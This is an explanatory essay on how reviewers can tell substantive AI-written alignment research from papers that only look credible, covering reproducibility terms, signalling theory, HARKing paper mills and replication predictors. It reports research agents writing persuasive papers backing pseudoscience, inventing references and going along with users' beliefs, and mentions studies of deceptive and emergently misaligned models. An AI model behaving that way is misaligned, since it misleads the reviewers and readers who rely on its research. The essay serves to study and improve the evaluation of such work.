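# Evaluating AI-Generated Alignment Research: Telling Substance from the Appearance of Credibility

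## What AI-written alignment research is and what a reviewer must decide

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. It includes training a chatbot not to lie, finding out why a model misbehaves after a certain kind of training, and arguing about which dangers a more capable system would bring. Until recently people did nearly all of this work, but research agents now do some of it. These are AI systems that carry out several steps of research by themselves, such as proposing an idea, writing the code, running the experiment and writing up the result.

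AI agents produce alignment research faster than people can check it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawn from conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes the same imbalance across much of science, where agents have made ideas easy to generate but testing them remains slow and expensive. An agent's paper has an abstract, references, tables and a limitations paragraph, and it looks much like one that took a person six months, so the reviewer has to work out whether it contains a result.

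### Three kinds of output

In some of this work, an AI agent devises a way to train a model, trains it, and reports how much the model's score changed on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents do this for ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

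Other work tries to explain a model's behaviour. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, for instance, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent trained models on only the style of such answers, and the broad misbehaviour did not follow. This work also produces numbers, but its claim is about why a model behaves as it does, and several explanations may fit the same numbers.

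Other work has no experiment for a reviewer to check, such as an account of how a system could come to do harm, an argument that a system is safe enough to release, or a proposal for a study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models judge pairs of safety research proposals. It uses the preferences of experienced researchers as its answer key, which suggests there is little else to score a proposal against.

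In a 2025 essay on whether people can safely automate alignment research, Joe Carlsmith sorts research in nearly the same way, by how people evaluate it. His three categories are "number go up" work, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research, where "you think about it, you argue, you come to a view" and no later result shows who was right.

How well today's agents perform depends heavily on the kind of work they get. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each. The agents did the engineering with almost no help, searching the literature, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. But they made little headway on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The sample is small,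 though a rerun of one question with a different model and different software went wrong in much the same ways. Agents do far better when a benchmark supplies the target. The best methods from the Anthropic agents beat the ideas of experienced researchers, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs.

In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026) argues for giving agents more tasks with a checkable score, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safety training). People would still have to decide which scores are worth improving, as frmsaul points out.

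### Four questions about one invented paper

Suppose an agent fine-tunes a small language model (trains it a little further) on 2,000 dialogues in which a speaker admits a mistake. Before and after this training, the agent gives the model 400 prompts that press it to state something false. The share of false answers falls from 38% to 20%. The agent writes this up as a method for making models more honest.

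A reviewer needs to know four things about this paper:

- Did the agent run the experiment it describes?
- Does the result survive other analyses and new data?
- Does the measurement stand for honesty?
- Does the answer matter?

A good answer to one of these does very little for the others.

A reviewer can use the code and logs to check whether the experiment happened as described. The agent may have trained on 200 dialogues but reported 2,000, or copied the 20% from an earlier version of the method. Recalculating the percentages from the saved answers could expose the copied figure, but it would not reveal the wrong dialogue count.

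For the question about other analyses and new data there is a settled vocabulary, or at least a recently settled one. Researchers had long used "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably, or with the meanings swapped. Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) fixed the terms for SCORE, a large programme on how far people can trust published findings in the social and behavioural sciences:

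- Reproducibility: the same question, the same data, the same analysis.
- Robustness: the same question and data, with other analyses that a researcher could justify.
- Replicability: the same question, with independent data.

A second researcher reruns the agent's script on the 800 saved answers and gets the same 38% and 20%, so the result is reproducible. She then looks at what the model did.

| | Before training | After training |
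|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 400 | 400 |
| Refusals to answer | 20 | 200 |
| False answers | 152 | 80 |
| True answers | 228 | 120 |
| False answers as a share of all prompts | 38% | 20% |
| False answers as a share of prompts answered | 40% | 40% |

The agent divided the number of false answers by the number of all prompts, so every refusal counted in the model's favour. The result is reproducible but not robust, because the effect disappears when you divide by only the prompts the model answered, which is at least as reasonable. The model learned to decline, but when it does answer, it states falsehoods exactly as often as before.

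In a second version of the example, refusals stay at 20 and false answers drop from 152 to 76. The share of false answers falls by half under either analysis, so the result is robust. But when another team writes 400 new prompts and repeats the training, false answers go from 39% to 37%, so the result does not replicate. The original training may have taught the model something about the wording of the original prompts, or the agent may have tried many versions and reported the one that did best by chance. The Center for Open Science reports that the SCORE researchers found the same kind of gap in real papers, where successful reproduction does not by itself imply successful replication.

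Applying the definitions to machine learning requires some choices. In a psychology study, independent data usually means new participants. For a trained model, it could mean new prompts, a new training run from a different random start, or a different model. These tests differ considerably in severity, so a reviewer who reads that a result "replicated" should find out which of them it passed.

Even if the effect holds up everywhere, it may have nothing to do with honesty. A model could learn to recognise prompts that pressure it and behave well on those, while misleading users who ask ordinary questions. Repeating the measurement cannot expose this, because every repetition measures the same wrong thing. A similar problem arose in one of the real papers, the agent's paper on personas (the characters that a language model can adopt). Kirgis and colleagues report that an expert reviewer called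 a measure it used "weak and potentially circular". The AI reviewer that the agent consulted had asked how a fixed word list could measure wordiness rather than topic.

Whether an answer matters is the hardest of the four to settle. The study describes the finding about harmful style as potentially interesting and counterintuitive. The AI reviewer, apparently discussing the same finding, wrote that training on a benign tone and then seeing no harmful actions was "close to definitional". People could accept every number in the paper and still disagree about whether the finding matters.

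### From a checked proof to a judgement call

In formal mathematics, a reviewer can ignore almost everything about how a result looks, because a computer can check every step of the proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic working with the company's AI, Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. There was no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), only a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

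A day later, the people who maintain Lean's mathematics certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four conditions it met. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct; it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code exactly matches the formal statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof, and two of them have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs the work as it happened, including the successful compilation of all 175,187 modules.

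None of this required anyone to trust Alpöge or Claude, find the writing persuasive, or even understand the argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the ideas behind it.

Even here, a person has to check that the formal statement means what its label suggests, though this was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and any *n* of at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would. A paper can also differ from its code. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean files, about 38 had files that did not state the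 paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that they did.

Most research is less clear-cut than this. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a range from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, to fuzzy ones, where they may reasonably differ. Fuzziness alone does little harm. People are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, for example, even though the criteria are hard to specify. The problem is with what the paper calls hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more of them does not help.

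Much alignment research lies towards that end because it studies properties that researchers cannot measure directly. For example, they cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious damage to find out whether it would. Instead they measure proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, the behaviour of weaker models trained to misbehave, or warning signs inside a network. Somebody then has to judge how much a proxy reveals about the property it stands in for. In reporting its own agents' results, Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri, its tool for auditing models in simulated conversations, are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

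Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about evaluating experimental alignment research, because he thinks it resembles physics or biology, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. He worries mostly about conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues attribute that good record to repeated correction. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. In alignment, however, an overoptimistic safety judgement could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody finds the mistake.

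They disagree less than it seems, because a single paper usually makes both kinds of claim, and an agent can put both in one sentence of an abstract. Anyone with the code and a graphics card can test the claim that a small model's score fell from 38% to 19%, so Carlsmith's comparison with ordinary science suits it well. It doesn't suit the claim that the same training would keep a far more capable system honest, because no one can safely test that by trial and error.

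### Credibility markers and substantive results

A credibility marker is a feature of a paper that readers take as a sign of quality without testing the result, such as fluent prose, a long list of citations, equations, or a prestigious venue. A substantive result is a claim that is true as stated, supported by the evidence offered, and informative about the question asked. The Center for Open Science uses "credibility" to mean the confidence that a study's methods warrant, which is a more demanding standard than these markers, but it still warns that "credible" does not mean "true."

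A claim can miss any part of that definition while the paper around it looks fine. The second agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues was looking for a way to detect when the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. It tried six statistics of its own design, found no advantage in any of them, and concluded that the model's internals held no usable signal. That conclusion might be true, but six failures do not support it, and the expert reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step "a huge leap". Other claims are well supported but teach readers nothing, such as a result that is "close to definitional".

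Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the paper itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. One can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by checking its contents or by looking into how it was written, and most people do some of each. Reviewers rely on process more than they notice. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to get the right answer, but that evidence is harder to get for an AI agent.

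How strongly a result supports a claim also depends on the process that produced it. A fall from 38% to 19% is decent evidence if it came from the first attempt but much weaker if it was the best of fifty, and the two write-ups could be identical. Kirgis and colleagues raise the same problem for whole papers, since a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. Logs and a count of attempts would help, as would a description of the method that the agent files before it sees any result, which Chen and colleagues required of their agents.

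The process hardly mattered for the Riemann proof, since the checkers would have rejected a bad proof from anyone. But knowledge of the process may be most of the evidence a reviewer has about a research proposal. Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation of an AI as a question of how its behaviour generalises from work that people can check well to work that they cannot. Most of the available evidence comes from the checkable work.

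## How polish, citations and technical style lose their value as evidence

Reviewers seldom rerun an experiment, so they judge a paper partly by how clearly it describes the method, whether it cites the right earlier work and whether the equations make sense. For a long time this worked fairly well. A researcher who had done the experiment could describe it in an afternoon, but one who hadn't would need to invent a procedure that an expert would believe and learn the notation and literature well enough to discuss them, which might have been more work than doing the experiment.

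Economists call this kind of evidence a signal, after Michael Spence's 1973 theory. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study of how people judge each other by their written messages, applies the theory to writing: the harder a signal is to send, the more credible it is. Sending it also has to be easier for people who have something real to show. Otherwise everyone would send the signal, or nobody would.

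The best measurements of what happens when a written signal no longer takes effort to produce come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for small coding jobs with a short written proposal. Before language models, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a programmer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Employers were right to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the programmer would finish the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the older market without written signals, employers hired the ablest fifth of programmers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

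*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI tool for writing cover letters on the same site. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between how well letters were tailored and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to applicants' work histories instead. Reviewers could similarly rely on an author's name and university, but a new research agent has no work history. Reviewers also have a harder job than the employers, who usually find out soon whether the code works.

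### What a marker is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the loss. Take 100 papers, of which 50 are sound, so the base rate (the share that are sound before anyone looks at them) is 50%. Some marker, say a fluent and well-referenced introduction, appears on 90% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones. A reviewer who sees the marker should then be 75% confident:

P(sound | marker) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

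The marker's value as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the marker appears in sound work than in unsound work. If it appears in 90% of sound papers and 30% of unsound ones, the ratio is 3. If unsound papers also start to carry it 90% of the time, the ratio drops to 1, and a reviewer who was 50% confident before seeing the marker stays at 50%, even though the sound papers are as good and as well written as before.

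| | Sound papers with the marker | Unsound papers with the marker | Share of marked papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker is hard to fake | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 75% |
| Marker is easy to fake | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% |
| Easy to fake, and three times as many unsound papers | 45 of 50 | 135 of 150 | 25% |

The last row also includes a drop in the base rate of sound papers. Tools that make the marker easier to produce also make papers easier to write, and the base rate falls if most of the extra papers are unsound.

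Clumsy writing also becomes weaker evidence. In the first row, only 5 of the 40 papers without the marker are sound, so bad writing is a useful warning. In the second row, 5 of the 10 papers without the marker are sound.

Three things can push the share of unsound papers that have the marker up towards 90%. The marker can become so easy to imitate that anyone can produce it. A producer can write many drafts and show only the one that passes. Or training can make a model good at winning approval, so even its first draft has the markers. A reviewer has to respond to each of these differently.

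### Cheap imitation

The largest study of language models' effect on science is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to three archives between January 2018 and June 2024, and used word frequencies in the abstracts to estimate which authors had used a language model. After adopting the models, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who hadn't, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities.

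They then examined more than 260,000 manuscripts written since 2023 to see whether the complexity of the writing, measured by sentence and word length, was related to publication in a peer-reviewed venue. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. A reviewer who still treated complex writing as a sign of quality would therefore have been misled when judging AI-assisted papers.

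But publication is only a rough proxy for quality. A preprint from early 2024 had only a few months to pass review before the data ended. Reviewers may also have liked complicated prose, in which case it was never as informative about quality as the older correlation suggests. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation, and their data predate today's models by two years. A current model can write plainly if asked, so the reversal may well fade, but the older correlation seems less likely to return.

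Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, an alignment research meeting on what happens inside neural networks, rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026. The share with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026. The 2026 programme chairs ran every submission through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, and found that single-author papers contained more AI text than average. They did not try to separate the effect of AI from the ordinary growth of a young field.

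The chairs are specialists in the subject, but they often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it was claiming. They rejected 59 of the 801 papers before review because the abstracts were incomprehensible or the references were obviously invented. Many other weak papers went on to reviewers, who complained about the time they took. Most of these papers don't seem to have fooled anyone for long, but they still did harm, because experts had to read them closely to discover that they had no substance, when a glance would once have been enough.

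### Selection among many drafts

Suppose a filter wrongly passes 10% of unsound papers. The filter could be a referee, a significance test or an AI reviewer, which a fabricated paper can also fool. A single unsound paper has a 10% chance of getting through. But a producer who tries 20 of them will see all 20 fail only 0.9²⁰ of the time, or about 12%, so at least one gets through with probability 88%. (This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent. Twenty near-copies of one paper would tend to fail together.)

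Suppose the filter passes 90% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones. If every producer submits one paper and half of the papers are sound, then 90% of those that pass are sound, so passing is good evidence. But suppose half the producers submit one sound paper each, while the other half each try 20 unsound ones and show only one that passed. About 90% of the first group and 88% of the second will then have a paper to show, so a paper that passed is about as likely to be unsound as sound, even though the filter hasn't changed. A filter ten times as strict, which passes 1% of unsound papers, would fix this only until the second group started trying about 210 papers each.

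Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, built a production line of this sort as a demonstration. They began with 31,460 candidate signals, combinations of figures from company accounts that might predict which shares will do well. Removing duplicates and signals with too little data left 17,074. Of these, 7,102 passed a simple test at the 5% level. About 850 would have passed by luck if none predicted anything. Stricter tests cut the number to 183, and a comparison with more than 200 known predictors cut it to 96.

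So the demanding filter covered the numbers but not the theories. Novy-Marx and Velikov gave the results to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote three complete papers about each signal, 288 in all, each with a different economic explanation of why the signal works. Another model generated names for the signals, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for a company's current assets divided by its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The data mining and testing took about a day of computing, and the writing took minutes. The papers' listed author is I. M. Harking, after HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known.

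Readers normally treat a theory that predicts the pattern in the data as a point in a paper's favour. Here the model saw the pattern first and then wrote three theories for each of the 96 signals, so it would have produced a fitting theory whether or not that theory was true. The fit therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence for the theory. A reader who saw only one of the 288 papers could not tell from its theory that two rival versions existed.

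Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work* describes the later, published version of the project, which used a newer model to turn 95 signals into 380 papers in roughly 12 hours. Novy-Marx and Velikov had four papers for each signal. One explained the signal by the slow spread of information among investors, one by firms' production, one by consumption, and one by whatever explanation the model chose.

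Language models are only partly to blame for this. Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that finance referees often encourage HARKing by people when they insist on an "economic story". They cite a 2024 working paper by Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, which found that predictors from peer-reviewed articles kept only about half of their power on new data, much the same as predictors from plain data mining. If that is right, an economic story was already weak evidence that a predictor would hold up when researchers had to write the story themselves.

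Citation counts are just as easy to inflate. Each of the 288 papers cites Novy-Marx at least three times and Velikov at least four. If Google Scholar indexed them all separately, the two would gain at least 864 and 1,152 citations, respectively. Some of the papers also cite work that does not exist.

### Training that rewards approval

A paper can be full of credibility markers even if nobody set out to imitate good work and the agent wrote only one draft. Developers commonly train chat models by having people compare answers, then making the kind they prefer more likely. If raters like both true answers and convincing ones, and can't always tell them apart, the training strengthens both. This selection takes place over a great many answers before the agent starts on its paper, so it wouldn't appear in a log of the agent's attempts.

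*PseudoBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and two Chinese universities, tests seven research agents on 200 pieces of pseudoscience, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine. Each agent is given the claims with some supposed evidence and is asked to write a full paper on each. The agents took 210 to 835 seconds per paper on average, and none openly refused more than 4% of the claims.

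The best agent's headline "resistance" figure was only 27.4%, which is a score based on ratings of its papers, not the share of claims it resisted. A language model rated each paper on how much it resembled a proper academic report, how faithfully it kept to the claim and how persuasive it was. Resistance is 100 minus the average of those three ratings, so even a perfect refutation would lose a third of its marks for being well presented.

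The original prompt in *PseudoBench* asked for a paper supporting a pseudoscientific claim. When *PseudoBench* switched to neutral wording, the share of papers in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in effect rejected the claim rose from 7% to 48.5%, while the score for report quality fell by 0.9 from 90 out of 100. Anyone judging the papers by structure, abstract, figures and formatting would have had almost no way to tell the batch that nearly always backed the pseudoscience from the batch that did so about half the time.

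The same comparison suggests that much of the bad behaviour was obedience, since it stopped when the instruction was removed. But Codex still supported the claim 51.5% of the time without being told to. That fits the idea that training for approval makes models go along with whatever the user seems to believe, and *PseudoBench* cites earlier research on sycophancy in support. It also mentions pseudoscience in the training data as a possible cause, and the experiment does not separate the two.

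The agents stuck more closely to false claims in physics, engineering and earth science (86 to 87 out of 100) than in mathematics or mysticism (about 74). *PseudoBench* suggests that this is because agents can borrow formulas and models from physics, often with no quick calculation that would expose the error, while a mathematical claim can be disproved immediately. Much alignment research is closer to physics in this respect.

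References were also weak evidence of a paper's quality. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, included the most, about ten per paper, and the judging model flagged 9.1% of them as possibly invented. Across all seven agents, that rate ranged from 3.9% to 18%. Most of the references in these papers about perpetual motion were therefore probably real, and a reviewer who checked only that they existed would have accepted them.

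### Is AI-written prose a bad sign?

Even if polish no longer separates good papers from bad ones, marking down anything that reads like AI would penalize a lot of sound research, because good researchers use these tools too, especially when English is not their first language. In *Bridging Language Barriers*, Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025) found that language models have narrowed the gap in vocabulary range between native and non-native English-speaking authors. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024, up to 22% of text in computer science papers showed signs of language model use.

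The most careful test comes from a management journal. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science*, where they work as editors, and followed what happened to each one. These are the results for papers that arrived after ChatGPT:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
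|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

A little AI writing did no harm, and the small advantage in the second row could easily be chance. Heavy use went with much worse results. Overall, 10.3% of papers got an invitation to revise, and papers whose abstracts scored over 70% were about two thirds less likely than average to get one. A high score is therefore real evidence, but it is a poor screen because 89% of the papers that got no invitation scored under 70%.

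Heavy users of AI may also differ from other authors. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI writing on the journal's decisions was no longer statistically significant. The comparison only includes authors who submitted more than once, but it suggests that the prose partly indicated who had written the paper. The evidence also goes against the optimistic half of the objection. Heavily AI-written abstracts were harder to read, with longer words and more jargon, and authors from institutions in non-English-speaking countries got no better decisions when they used AI.

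Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among preprints written without AI help, harder prose was associated with publication. Gartenberg and colleagues used the same readability formula and found that easier-to-read submissions to *Organization Science* were less likely to be rejected without review. Evidently, readability did not have one consistent meaning as a marker of quality, even before language models arrived.

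Machine-learning conferences show a similar gap in scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 who wrote their own reviews gave AI-assisted papers an average score of 4.15 and other papers 5.12. Reviewers who had AI help gave 4.78 and 5.37. Once the study allowed for the quality of the papers, it found that reviewers with AI help were more lenient towards weak papers in general, whether or not those papers were AI-assisted, rather than favouring AI-assisted work. The same leniency may explain a result from the interpretability workshop, where 24 heavily AI-written papers received both kinds of review and the scores in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher.

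All of these studies depend on what a detector can pick up. The chairs of the position-paper track at NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, tried Pangram on ten passages and found that it did not flag proofreading or light copy-editing but did flag text that a model had composed. If authors thoroughly rework a model's draft, the result can be classified as human. The detector therefore picks out people who left the model's text largely unchanged, and who are probably less careful on average. Even among these people, the chairs concede that responsible heavy users often look the same as irresponsible ones. In doubtful cases, they asked authors for a version history showing that the ideas came before the AI's edits.

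None of this helps when research agents wrote every paper under review from start to finish. Sound and unsound papers alike read like AI, so that style has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reviewer has only the base rate to go on.

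## Which features of a paper predict that its result replicates

Because fluent prose is little help in judging an AI-written paper, readers may look to its sample size, p-value, venue and, eventually, citations. To learn whether any of these predict that a result will replicate, researchers have to repeat many studies and compare those that replicated with those that didn't. Social scientists have done far more of this than machine-learning researchers, so most of the evidence comes from studies of people.

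The largest effort of this kind is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers worked on claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from criminology to marketing. The US defence research agency DARPA funded the programme, which began in 2019 and released its main results in April 2026. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed* (2026), Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, says the goal was to find out whether researchers could create automated indicators of credibility. People evaluating large numbers of AI-written papers would want something similar.

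### How often published results replicate

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), the replication part of SCORE, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. All the claims were positive results, meaning that the original studies had reported an effect. The replication teams used the original materials when available, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had over a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. Tyner and colleagues drew the papers at random, but they could test a paper only if a suitable team volunteered and had the resources to do the work. Out of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started on 198 and finished 164.

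The replications gave a statistically significant result in the same direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55%. Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the figure is 49%. In another 10% of papers, the new result was significant but went against the original pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because a sample of positive results includes many studies that overestimated their effect by chance.

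No field stood out, with replication rates ranging from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education. The education figure is based on 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be chance. A reader who knew only that a well-known journal had published one of these papers would have been about right to give it a 50% chance of replicating.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates between 28.6% and 74.8%. Suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people found 0.10 (the medians in their data). The replication is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02, so it succeeds by the usual criterion. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. That range excludes 0.25, so the replication fails by the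 criterion with the lowest success rate, which requires the interval to contain the original effect. The criterion with the highest success rate requires the combined effect of the two studies to be significant. This replication meets it, and would still meet it with a correlation of only 0.02, because the combined effect includes the original result.

When a method is meant to make an AI system safer, the size of its effect may matter more than whether it has one. A training method that removes only a fifth as much deception as its paper reported can still count as replicated by the usual criterion.

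### Strength of evidence, effect size and sample size

Studies of what predicts replication mostly report correlations, which are hard to picture. Suppose half of all papers replicate and half of all papers have a given feature. If the correlation between the two is 0.30, 65% of the papers with the feature replicate, compared with 35% of those without it. If the correlation is 0.10, the replication rates are 55% and 45%.

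Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, combined 131 replications from four earlier projects in psychology and economics. The best predictors of success were the original study's statistical results, mainly the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. Results with smaller p-values replicated more often, with a correlation of about 0.38 in strength, and the correlation for effect size was 0.26. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a result that only just reaches significance, with a p-value of 0.05, has a 10% to 25% chance, depending on the field, of being significant again in a new study of the same size.

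*Challenging the N-Heuristic* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 307 replications in psychology and found almost no correlation (−0.02) between the original sample size and replication success. The correlation for effect size was 0.21. Yet when the researchers asked 215 psychologists what makes a study replicable, sample size came top of the list.

A larger sample does make any given study more reliable, but researchers tend to use large samples to look for small effects; the correlation between sample size and effect size was −0.49. The strength of the evidence for a correlation *r* in a sample of *n* people grows roughly with *r*√*n*, so a study with *r* = 0.25 and 206 people provides about as much evidence as one with *r* = 0.125 and four times as many people (824). When Li and colleagues put both features into one model, so that it compared studies with effects of similar size, larger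 samples were associated with more replication.

Outside the social sciences, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* also reports that larger effects replicated more often than smaller ones, and it found no strong support for five other candidate explanations for success or failure. Still, none of these features helps a reviewer much. In Li and colleagues' data, knowing the effect size as well as the basic study design explained less than 3% more of the variation in outcomes than knowing the design alone.

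### What the paper claims and how it tested it

Interaction claims replicate much less often than simpler ones. An interaction claim states that one thing's effect depends on another, for example that a training method makes a model more honest, but only in long conversations. In the data from Altmejd and colleagues, 8 of 41 interaction claims replicated, against 48 of 90 simpler ones. Interactions made up 14% of the findings that replicated and 44% of those that didn't, a likelihood ratio of about one third, so learning that a claim is an interaction should lower a reader's estimate that it will replicate from 50% to about 25%.

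Altmejd and colleagues suspect that in many of these studies, researchers looked for a simple effect, failed to find it, and then found something in part of the data. They also suggest that the replications may have been too small to detect real interactions, which require larger samples than simple effects.

Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, compared the designs of original experiments with how well their results replicated. They used 176 replications of published studies, done as coursework by graduate students at Stanford. Raters scored each replication's success from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.49. Studies that put the same participants through every condition averaged 0.65, against 0.36 for studies that compared separate groups of people. Studies that used several versions of the test material averaged 0.59, against 0.36 for those that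 used a single story or prompt per condition. The number of trials per participant also correlated weakly with success (0.18).

These features overlap with one another and with the subfield. Cognitive psychologists often run many trials on the same people, and cognitive psychology replicated better than social psychology in this sample (0.58 against 0.36). When Boyce and colleagues modeled all the features together, using the same participants throughout remained the strongest design feature, but the estimate was very uncertain. The students also had little time and money, and their samples were typically smaller than the originals, so some replications probably failed because of how they were run rather than because the original result was wrong.

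### Citations, prestige and press coverage

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, found that well-cited papers replicated less often, even though citations look like a record of other experts' approval. Among 80 papers from three replication projects, those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations by the end of 2019 than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap was widest for papers in *Nature* and *Science*. Only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

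Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees lower their standards when a result is interesting enough, though they cannot test this directly. Their comparison held up across 36 versions of the analysis. But citation counts are very uneven, so a few famous papers can shift an average substantially, and a 2020 paper, *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, reports that citations do not predict replicability. Researchers do seem to react to failed replications in the long run. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers and estimated that a published replication failure was associated with 14% fewer citations, whereas Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change. Taken together, these findings mean that a high citation count is almost no help in predicting whether a result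 will replicate, and is perhaps a weak sign that it won't.

*A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) found that papers were more likely to replicate if their authors had more publications and citations over their careers, but that the prestige of an author's university made no difference. Papers that got more media attention were less likely to replicate.

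Wu and colleagues trained a language-based model on the text of 388 papers with known replication outcomes, then used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 others, most of which nobody had repeated. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers (2023)*, a published letter, points out that the training data contained duplicate papers and that the model's estimates tracked language style, which does not cause a result to replicate. Experienced authors may simply write in a style that the model had learned to score highly.

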